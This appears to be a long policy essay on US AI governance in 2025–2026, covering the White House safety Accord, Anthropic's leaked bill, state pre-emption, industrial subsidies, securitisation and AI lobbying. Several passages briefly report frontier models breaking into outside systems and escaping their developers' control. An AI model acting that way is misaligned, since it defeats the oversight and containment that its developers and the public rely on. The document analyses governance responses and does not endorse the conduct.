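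American finance already has a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund it, and it examines them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises it. Such a body can pay enough to attract people who understand the models, which matters because the June order came without new money. The drawback is that the examiners depend on money from the firms they examine. FINRA is partly protected because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A lab that disliked an early verdict from Hassabis's body could ignore it and perhaps stop paying.

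Sacks has long argued for light regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting startups. The wider argument is that America leads because companies can release products without asking permission, that reviews tend to grow longer and more demanding, and that China would not wait. The White House made a version of this argument in June, when it said oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

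The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The June controls were the kind of arbitrary intervention that its supporters fear. But the administration that imposed them favoured a light touch, and it improvised because it had no rules to apply. Leaving companies alone also works only if they police themselves, and in September they formally promised to do so.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

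On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed a short agreement. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

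1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

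Banks organise their controls in much the same way, because the people who build a product are poor judges of its risks. Someone else inside the company checks their work, and someone outside reviews those checks. The reference to unintended access shows that the signatories had learned from the summer's events, since a control that operates during training can catch problems that a test before launch would miss.

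With a bank, however, a government supervisor can inspect the books and impose penalties. Under the Accord, all the reports end up with the company's own board. The Accord creates no new legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor told the board that a model was dangerous and the board released it anyway, the Accord would give nobody outside the company the power to stop the release. A board may not be able to stop a determined chief executive either, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

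Even as the leaders were signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If that is right, people at OpenAI had noticed the problem but nobody could make the executives listen, and a promise without a penalty doesn't change that.

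The Accord has some value because employees and journalists can hold a company to a public promise, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies whose public promises deceive consumers. The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and treated the matter as more or less settled.

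The same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order renaming AI, and asked Congress to write the new term into law. The two documents are easy to misread together because the Accord covers the controls companies should have on frontier models, including today's, and not superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A reader who saw only the Accord's title could wrongly conclude that the government and the labs have agreed on how to handle the superintelligence that Amodei and Altman say they fear.

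### Anthropic's leaked bill

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a stricter proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and would set standards and licences for the evaluators, not for the models. Trahan has said she decided to work on the bill because of Mythos, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too requires outside evaluation, but its rule for blocking a model is demanding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to meet all of these conditions:

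- It is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

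Had the trigger been in force in 2026, it would very probably have prevented the June controls. According to Anthropic, the government had evidence of a few minor flaws, which is far short of $1 billion in damage. The summer's break-ins probably would not have met the trigger either. They involved models acting outside their developers' control, but the department would have had to show that a far more destructive incident was about to happen.

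The word "imminent" could cause the most trouble. If testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of anyone planning to try, a judge could reasonably refuse to block the model because the danger, though foreseeable, might be years away. Delay could also be a problem. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, and if the company published the model's weights in that time, the court could no longer order anything useful.

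In the bill's favour, it would stop a president from punishing a lab by calling its model dangerous, which was a real risk given Anthropic's experience over the previous year. A company spokesperson said that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Congress could meet both concerns by letting the department halt a release for two weeks on its own authority, then requiring it to convince a judge to extend the halt. American courts already grant temporary orders of about that length in urgent cases.

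The rules for evaluators are harder to defend. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the lab could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The lab could still hire the least demanding evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could improve the rules. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

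### Overriding state laws

Both bills would pre-empt, or override, some state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state stop a release. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a single national policy, but a president can't cancel state laws by order, so pre-emption largely depends on Congress.

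A developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty different sets of tests would waste a lot of effort. But the burden looks small so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the ones that became law were modest and close to what companies already did. Pre-emption would therefore matter less for existing state laws than for the stronger ones states might pass next.

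*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's October draft would replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June position only if it is rigorous, which is difficult to argue when its evaluators are self-certified. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

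### Whether large labs want rules that shut out rivals

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its biggest firms, gets the regulation that suits it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, and the charge against the large AI labs goes roughly like this:

1. Testing, audits and reports cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take a bigger share of the small company's income.
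2. The large labs help to write the rules, and propose what they already do.
3. Rules that change nothing for them can still keep out competitors.
4. Their warnings about danger are therefore at least partly a way to protect their position.

The labs accept part of the second premise. When Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025, it said the requirements would formalise practices it and other frontier companies already followed. But it also praised the law for applying to large companies and exempting startups. This exemption is the main reply to the charge, because a rule whose duties fall on the companies asking for it would be a poor way to shut out everyone else.

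The reply works better for startups than for mid-sized companies. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. If a full set of audits cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.02 percent of its revenue, based on its annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion in May. A company just over the threshold would pay about 2 percent, and companies of that size are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Even so, 2 percent is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

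In the complaints Nolan heard about the August framework, smaller and open-source labs worried that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has approved, while nobody can tell these labs whether their own models could qualify. The labs also weren't present when officials explained the rules. Their complaints are useful evidence because they should know what is holding them back, and the cost of complying was not their main concern. Open-weight models seem to have been left out of the review altogether, which spares their developers some work.

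So the complaints support a charge of favouritism more than the classic one about burdens. A voluntary review can work as a seal of approval, which helps the companies that can get it. Critics of the June order had already predicted that businesses might refuse to buy a model that hadn't been through federal review. The selection of "trusted partners" adds to the advantage, since large banks and technology companies get the strongest models first. Part of this may be unintended, because the administration briefed the companies whose models it was most worried about, apart from the Chinese ones, and those are naturally the biggest.

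Anthropic's leaked bill is also evidence against the usual version of the charge, that AI companies support regulation to burden their rivals with paperwork. A company with that aim would support the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators, but Anthropic proposed cheaper ones that anyone could hire. The draft looks self-interested in a different way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

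Most of what the smaller labs object to would be easy to fix. The government could publish the general criteria and the timetable, and let any developer submit a model, open or closed. It could do both without making the tests easier or revealing what is in them.

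## Public money, energy and chips for AI

AI companies disagree about how strictly the government should test their models, but nearly all of them want its help with electricity and construction. Their case takes the forecast that AI will soon decide which states are powerful and adds four steps:

1. AI needs enormous numbers of chips, datacentres to hold them and power plants to run them.
2. China's government can direct money, land and electricity to all of these, while American companies wait for permits.
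3. Left alone, private companies will therefore build less in the United States than national security requires.
4. So the government should treat datacentres, power plants and chip factories as strategic assets and help to build them.

Economists use the term "industrial policy" for such help to chosen industries. The third step is the most doubtful, though it is much stronger for electricity than for money. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House in March that "hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds" were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. Investors that eager don't obviously need a subsidy, though Lehane warned that the money might go to Chinese-backed projects instead. He also complained that a new power line can take ten years or more, and investors can't solve that problem by themselves.

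On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again, mostly about electricity, which he called "a strategic asset". China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) Much of the new capacity in both countries was solar or wind, which produces, on average, less than its rated capacity, and most of China's new electricity will go to factories and homes rather than AI. Even so, China is building power plants so quickly that it is unlikely to run short of electricity for its datacentres.

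### What the companies requested

The White House had asked for advice in early 2025 on a national AI Action Plan. Just Security found that the replies converged on infrastructure and energy, export controls and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. OpenAI's reply, which Lehane signed, had five parts:

- **Federal rules.** Companies that voluntarily shared information with the government would get relief from state laws on frontier models.
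- **Exports.** The government would promote American AI in countries that accepted "democratic AI principles", and keep it from China.
- **Copyright.** American developers would keep the freedom to train models on copyrighted work.
- **Infrastructure.** The government would speed up permits, expand the grid and help to finance datacentres.
- **Government use.** Agencies would approve and buy AI tools faster. Security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector.

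Lehane tied even copyright to national security. If Chinese developers could train on everything and Americans couldn't, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This stretches the argument a long way, because a duty to pay authors would raise American labs' costs without necessarily cutting them off from the data. Anthropic remained a leading lab after its settlement over pirated books.

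Anthropic (2025) asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI alone by 2027, roughly what the United States had added in 2024. It also wanted faster permits, the use of federal land and existing federal money for energy projects, and it warned that developers might otherwise move overseas. Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

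Google asked for energy reforms, export rules that would let it sell AI services abroad, and continued access to data for training. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google also wanted incentives for utilities to use their existing equipment more efficiently. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had published requests in January 2025, mainly for research funding, worker training and help with exports. OpenAI, which was losing money, went furthest in asking for help with finance, while Google and Microsoft could pay for datacentres out of their profits.

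### What the Action Plan granted

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan isn't binding, as TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives* points out, so "granted" below means only that the White House adopted a request as a goal.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for datacentres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Exemptions from some environmental reviews, and quicker procedures | Granted |
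| Federal land for datacentres and power plants | Anthropic | Agencies are to identify suitable sites | Granted |
| A national target for new power | Anthropic | A general plan for the grid, without a number | Partly granted |
| A law to expand power lines and pipelines | OpenAI | Upgrades to existing power lines, but no new law | Partly granted |
| More use of AI by federal agencies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Access for every employee whose work could benefit | Granted |
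| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Export packages of chips, models and software | Granted |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Better enforcement and new limits on parts of chipmaking machines | Partly granted |
| Government tests for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tests in partnership with developers | Granted |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | Less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Partly granted |
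| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Not granted |
| Guarantees, purchase commitments and tax credits for datacentres | OpenAI | Nothing | Not granted |

The two refusals were less firm than they look. When Trump launched the plan, he said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they learned from. That day he also signed an order on datacentre permits, which repeated many of the plan's measures, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). But the order went beyond the plan on money by directing the Commerce Department to start offering financial support to large datacentre projects. It listed loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements as possible forms of support.

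Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's help with energy and the wider federal use of AI. But it objected that the plan did not require labs to publish their safety tests, and that the administration had just reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

### Who loses money if a datacentre fails

In a separate submission to the Energy Department, OpenAI asked for "innovative approaches to derisk private investment". A government can make an investment safer for a company by removing obstacles, or it can take over some of the possible loss. The main forms of support differ in how much they do of each:

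| Form of support | If the project fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and land | Investors bear the loss; the government may lose rent | The public gets rent and taxes, but neighbours may get pollution or higher power bills |
| Purchase commitment | Taxpayers may pay for computing or power they don't need | The government gets what it agreed to buy |
| Loan guarantee | Taxpayers repay part of the lender's loss | The government keeps any fee it charged |
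| Tax relief | The government has usually already given up the money | The company keeps the saving |
| Government shareholding | Taxpayers lose what they paid for the shares | Taxpayers share the profit |

A loan guarantee costs nothing on the day the government signs it, which makes it easy to mistake for free help. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion datacentre with $2 billion from its investors and an $8 billion loan. Demand disappoints, the company goes bankrupt, and the lender sells the building and chips for $3 billion. Someone has to bear the remaining $7 billion loss. These figures are invented, and the guarantee covers 80 percent of whatever the lender loses:

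| Loss, in billions of dollars | Investors | Lender | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| With a guarantee | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| With a guarantee and a $9 billion loan | 1 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The last row matters because a protected lender has less reason to insist that investors risk their own money. With an $8 billion loan and a 10 percent chance of failure, the guarantee costs taxpayers $400 million on average, so the government could expect to break even by charging a fee of that size. But if demand for AI collapsed, many datacentres would probably fail together. Ten identical guarantees would bring in $4 billion in fees but could cost $40 billion in a single year.

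On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make chips cheaper to finance and let the company borrow a larger share of their cost, as in the last row of the example. Within hours she said OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other labs would replace any that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its datacentres, and had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories.

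Altman's account fits Lehane's October letter, which asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers, metals and chip materials. But it doesn't fit his March letter, which supported "government offtake and guarantees" (offtake is a commitment to buy) to bring money into AI infrastructure. OpenAI had also used the unpopular word before, in a proposal that called for government "backstops" for expensive energy projects, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting*.

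The October letter contained a potentially much larger request. Lehane wanted Congress to make datacentres eligible for a tax credit that pays 35 percent of the cost of a chip factory. The datacentre in the example could then receive up to $3.5 billion whether it succeeded or failed, almost nine times the average cost of the guarantee. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's Stargate datacentre programme would involve over $400 billion of investment within three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would come to $140 billion.

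He presented this spending as a way to revive American manufacturing. Axios (2025) replied that datacentres could instead be taking energy and capital from other industries. So far that year, spending on building datacentres had risen by almost 18 percent, while spending on new factories had fallen by 2.5 percent.

### Federal stakes and OpenAI's public fund

A loan guarantee exposes taxpayers to a company's losses without giving them a share of its profits. In 2010 the Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million. Tesla repaid the loan early with interest, and its shareholders kept the enormous gains that followed. The department had also guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the money.

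Government stakes in companies would give the public part of the gains. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. In 2026 Trump said he might seek stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic too, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

A government that owned part of an AI lab would have a reason to regulate it leniently. If federal testers delayed the lab's next model, the value of the government's shares could fall. Officials would also find it harder to let the lab go bankrupt, so owning a stake might in effect commit the government to rescuing it without a vote.

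In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a different way to share the gains. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes the company's 13-page paper, which proposes rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises its proposals, which include higher taxes on capital, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, faster expansion of the grid, and audits for the few models that pose national security risks. The best-known idea is a Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would provide the initial money for the fund, which would pay dividends to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

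How much that would help depends on how much the companies give. If companies worth a combined $5 trillion gave the fund 5 percent of their shares, it would start with $250 billion. Paying out 4 percent annually would give each American about $30 a year.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company had received more than 400 responses by June. Goldman reported that critics saw the ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's paper as advertising by a company preparing to sell shares. The timing supports Salvaggio's view, but several of the ideas, such as heavier taxes on capital, would cost OpenAI's investors money if Congress adopted them.

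### What "sovereign AI" buys

Companies also use the security argument to sell AI to other countries. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. The AI Now Institute points out that sovereign AI would give Nvidia new customers if the big American cloud companies bought fewer chips. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", datacentres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and France announced €110 billion in AI investment pledges in February 2025.

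OpenAI for Countries, described in OpenAI (2025), offers datacentres inside the customer's country and a customised ChatGPT, in coordination with the US government. The French lab Mistral sells a European alternative, but the computing service it announced in June 2025 was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, so the alternative also depends on American hardware.

A foreign supplier can cut off some parts of a country's AI supply much faster than others. Chips that a country has already installed keep working if Washington bans further sales, although the country can't replace or add to them. Users can lose access to a closed model overnight, as foreign users of Claude found in June 2026. Hosting the model in a local datacentre doesn't fully solve this, because an American company must still obey American law, including a 2018 act that lets US authorities demand data it holds abroad. A government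 that runs an open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips is therefore far more independent than one that rents access to ChatGPT hosted in a local datacentre, though sellers call both sovereign.

Washington's purpose in exporting AI also differs from the buyers'. The White House wants allies to build on American technology so that they don't depend on America's rivals. This may suit a country that mainly fears China, but it doesn't suit one that wants to be able to refuse American demands.

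### Whether support comes with conditions

The AI Now Institute argues that the story of a race with China brings American companies government patronage and protects them from regulation. The institute says lobbyists used this story against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, and that it has since been used to justify direct investment and subsidies as well. Once politicians believe a company is vital to the nation, anyone who tries to hold it accountable can look disloyal, and the government may feel unable to let it fail.

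OpenAI's March 2025 submission fits this description well, because in it Lehane asked for both public finance and protection from state liability rules. Anthropic's fits less well, because the company asked for help with energy but also for tighter chip controls and more government testing, and said that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical security risks. Supporters of industrial policy can fairly reply that China does have an advantage in building power plants, regardless of who benefits from pointing it out, and that a government can speed up a permit without exempting anyone from the law.

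Anthropic's warning that labs might move overseas is a less persuasive reason to help them on easy terms. A lab that left would still need American chips, and the US government decides which countries can buy them in large numbers. It is therefore in a strong position to demand something in return for its help.

CNAS says companies' profits and the national interest are likely to diverge in consumer products and in companies' internal uses of AI. Businesses and government agencies tend to avoid risk, so they will often pay for safer AI. But consumers usually can't judge a model's safety, and much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. When companies use AI internally, for example to target advertisements, outsiders may not see what goes wrong. A subsidised datacentre could serve any of these uses, and one that mostly improves advertising does little for national security. The Action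 Plan partly addresses this by telling the Pentagon to seek agreements for priority access to computing in a national emergency.

CNAS also warns that if one supplier became too big to fail, the government would lose much of its power over that supplier. The think tank recommends that the government attach basic safety and security conditions when it approves AI infrastructure, and require companies to report serious risks from models they use internally. Such conditions are easiest to impose before construction starts, while the company still needs the permit.

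## How far these accounts have shaped policy

The Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much of what they had requested on permits, exports and government use of AI. This may reflect the companies' influence, but the White House may have wanted the same things anyway. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator.

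Four kinds of evidence could show more, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. An official uses the same phrases as a company or an essayist. Both may have picked them up elsewhere, or the company may have copied the official.
2. A policy changes soon after an essay, a meeting or a donation. Something else may have happened at the same time.
3. Officials say what persuaded them. They were there, but they may want to flatter an ally or hide a motive.
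4. A government does something that its promises, its voters and its own interests gave no reason to expect, and the argument is the best explanation left.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation, which describes how an argument can change what a government is able to do. Somebody with authority, such as a president or a respected expert, declares that a state or another group faces a threat to its existence. This securitises the issue only if an audience accepts the claim. Depending on the measure, the audience may be voters, a legislature or a handful of officials. If they accept it, the government can do things that people would normally reject, such as detaining suspects without trial.

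The number of deaths doesn't determine which issues get this treatment. A critique of Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical coal power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile killed five people there instead, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

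The critique draws on Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, which examined ten dangers to humanity, from atomic weapons to the loss of biodiversity. Governments can treat such a danger as a threat to everyone, which favours shared restraint, or as a threat to their own nation, which favours military strength. Sears found that when the national view prevailed, the great powers usually failed to deal with the common danger. Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times, "humanity" six times and "existential" seven times. Three of the uses of "existential" are about the race with China, and only one is clearly about AI's danger to humanity. The critique concludes that he is promoting the view with the worse record.

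Word counts are a rough measure, and Aschenbrenner also devotes a chapter to keeping superintelligence under control. Distrust between states could also explain Sears's pattern, because states that distrust each other are more likely to talk about national security and less likely to cooperate, whatever anyone writes.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that predicting a takeover of AI by the security services could help to bring it about. Several groups gain by making this prediction. Leading labs could get a protected position as government suppliers, defence companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who dislike ordinary regulation. Others then adjust their proposals to fit the policy they expect, until hardly anyone asks whether the security services should be in charge at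 all. Leicht thinks a takeover would be hard to reverse, and that secrecy would make it harder for outside experts and voters to object.

In March 2025, Leicht saw little sign that the takeover had begun. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and President Trump had presented Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion datacentre plan, almost entirely in terms of its civilian effects. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the director of the National Security Agency was deciding which models needed a government review, and the Director of National Intelligence was leading the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body on AI.

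Part of the prediction came true, but that doesn't mean the prediction caused it. Anthropic's Mythos had appeared in the meantime, and officials had reason to worry about it even if they had never read an essay on superintelligence. Real threats can be exaggerated, so someone still has to check how large this one is.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a technological race before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. In 1958 American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

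By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was about four, so the missile gap was in the United States' favour. Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

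The Soviet programme was real and grew quickly later in the 1960s, but the Air Force and Kennedy had overestimated its size and speed. American leaders did not cancel the missiles when better information corrected the estimate, because they had already made promises, and the armed forces and their suppliers had plans that depended on them.

People who warn about China's AI usually claim that the United States has a small lead, not that it is behind. That is easier to check than the number of hidden missiles, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. The aims of China's leaders are much harder to check. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a sceptic cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), called the race the "most dangerous fiction" in the title of a paper. The sceptics' case, set out in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of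 AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the race narrative are in the West, and many of them would profit from the policies it justifies. On this view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

This is a good objection to the claim that both governments are racing to reach the same goal. But China's government does want to lead the world in AI, so the competition itself is real.

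### What studies of influence have measured

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without their caveats. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's systems might one day help to cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

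Leach also quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have got it from that testimony. Leach gives examples rather than counts, and doesn't compare the senators' words with what they had said before they met the witnesses.

The direction of influence is just as unclear in the companies' written advice on the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal essay, finds that the big AI companies thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for example, wrote that "economic and national security interests" were best served by dynamic technology and open markets. But the White House had asked for ways to maintain American dominance in AI, so a company that wanted something from it had good reason to answer in the same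 terms.

Companies may also influence officials by supplying most of the information those officials see. To test this, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The results give little support to the idea that companies control what regulators know through public comments alone. However, the study did not measure what officials believed, and chief executives who can telephone the White House can make their case without citing evidence.

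Interviews can reach some of these private contacts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked how the industry exerts influence:

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which issues officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
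| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The industry's high status among officials | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of those interviewed didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They were more worried about weak regulation, or none, than about strict rules that shut out small competitors. Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in government, both as congressional staff, so the table mostly records what informed outsiders think. It also predates Aschenbrenner's essay and Trump's second term.

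Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases. Attempts to control the story, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, were among the most common. A study of news coverage can't show whether that argument changed any minister's vote.

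An experiment could isolate the effect of the argument by showing it to some people and not to others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an experiment for a different purpose, asking people in seven countries to choose between designs for AI regulation. People in the United States, China, Germany and Britain preferred to give authority to government rather than companies. This shows politicians what voters want when nobody has mentioned a race, but not whether voters would give it up to beat China.

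### Lobbyists, staff and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. People also move between government and industry. Dean Ball went from the White House to OpenAI, and David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a campaign group that favours AI development, include executives of Sacks's firm. Such ties help companies get their arguments to officials quickly, though an administration may also hire people because they already agree with it.

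The companies' most visible attempt to influence Congress was through super PACs in the November 2026 midterm elections. These groups can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

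The table combines results from Stan and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance also campaigns for stronger regulation.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
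| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who had helped write New York's law on frontier AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

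A super PAC's overall win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group can raise that rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that the cryptocurrency group Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

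Leading the Future was in trouble well before election day. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no donations between July and September, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI groups' change of tactics to a backlash from voters in both parties.

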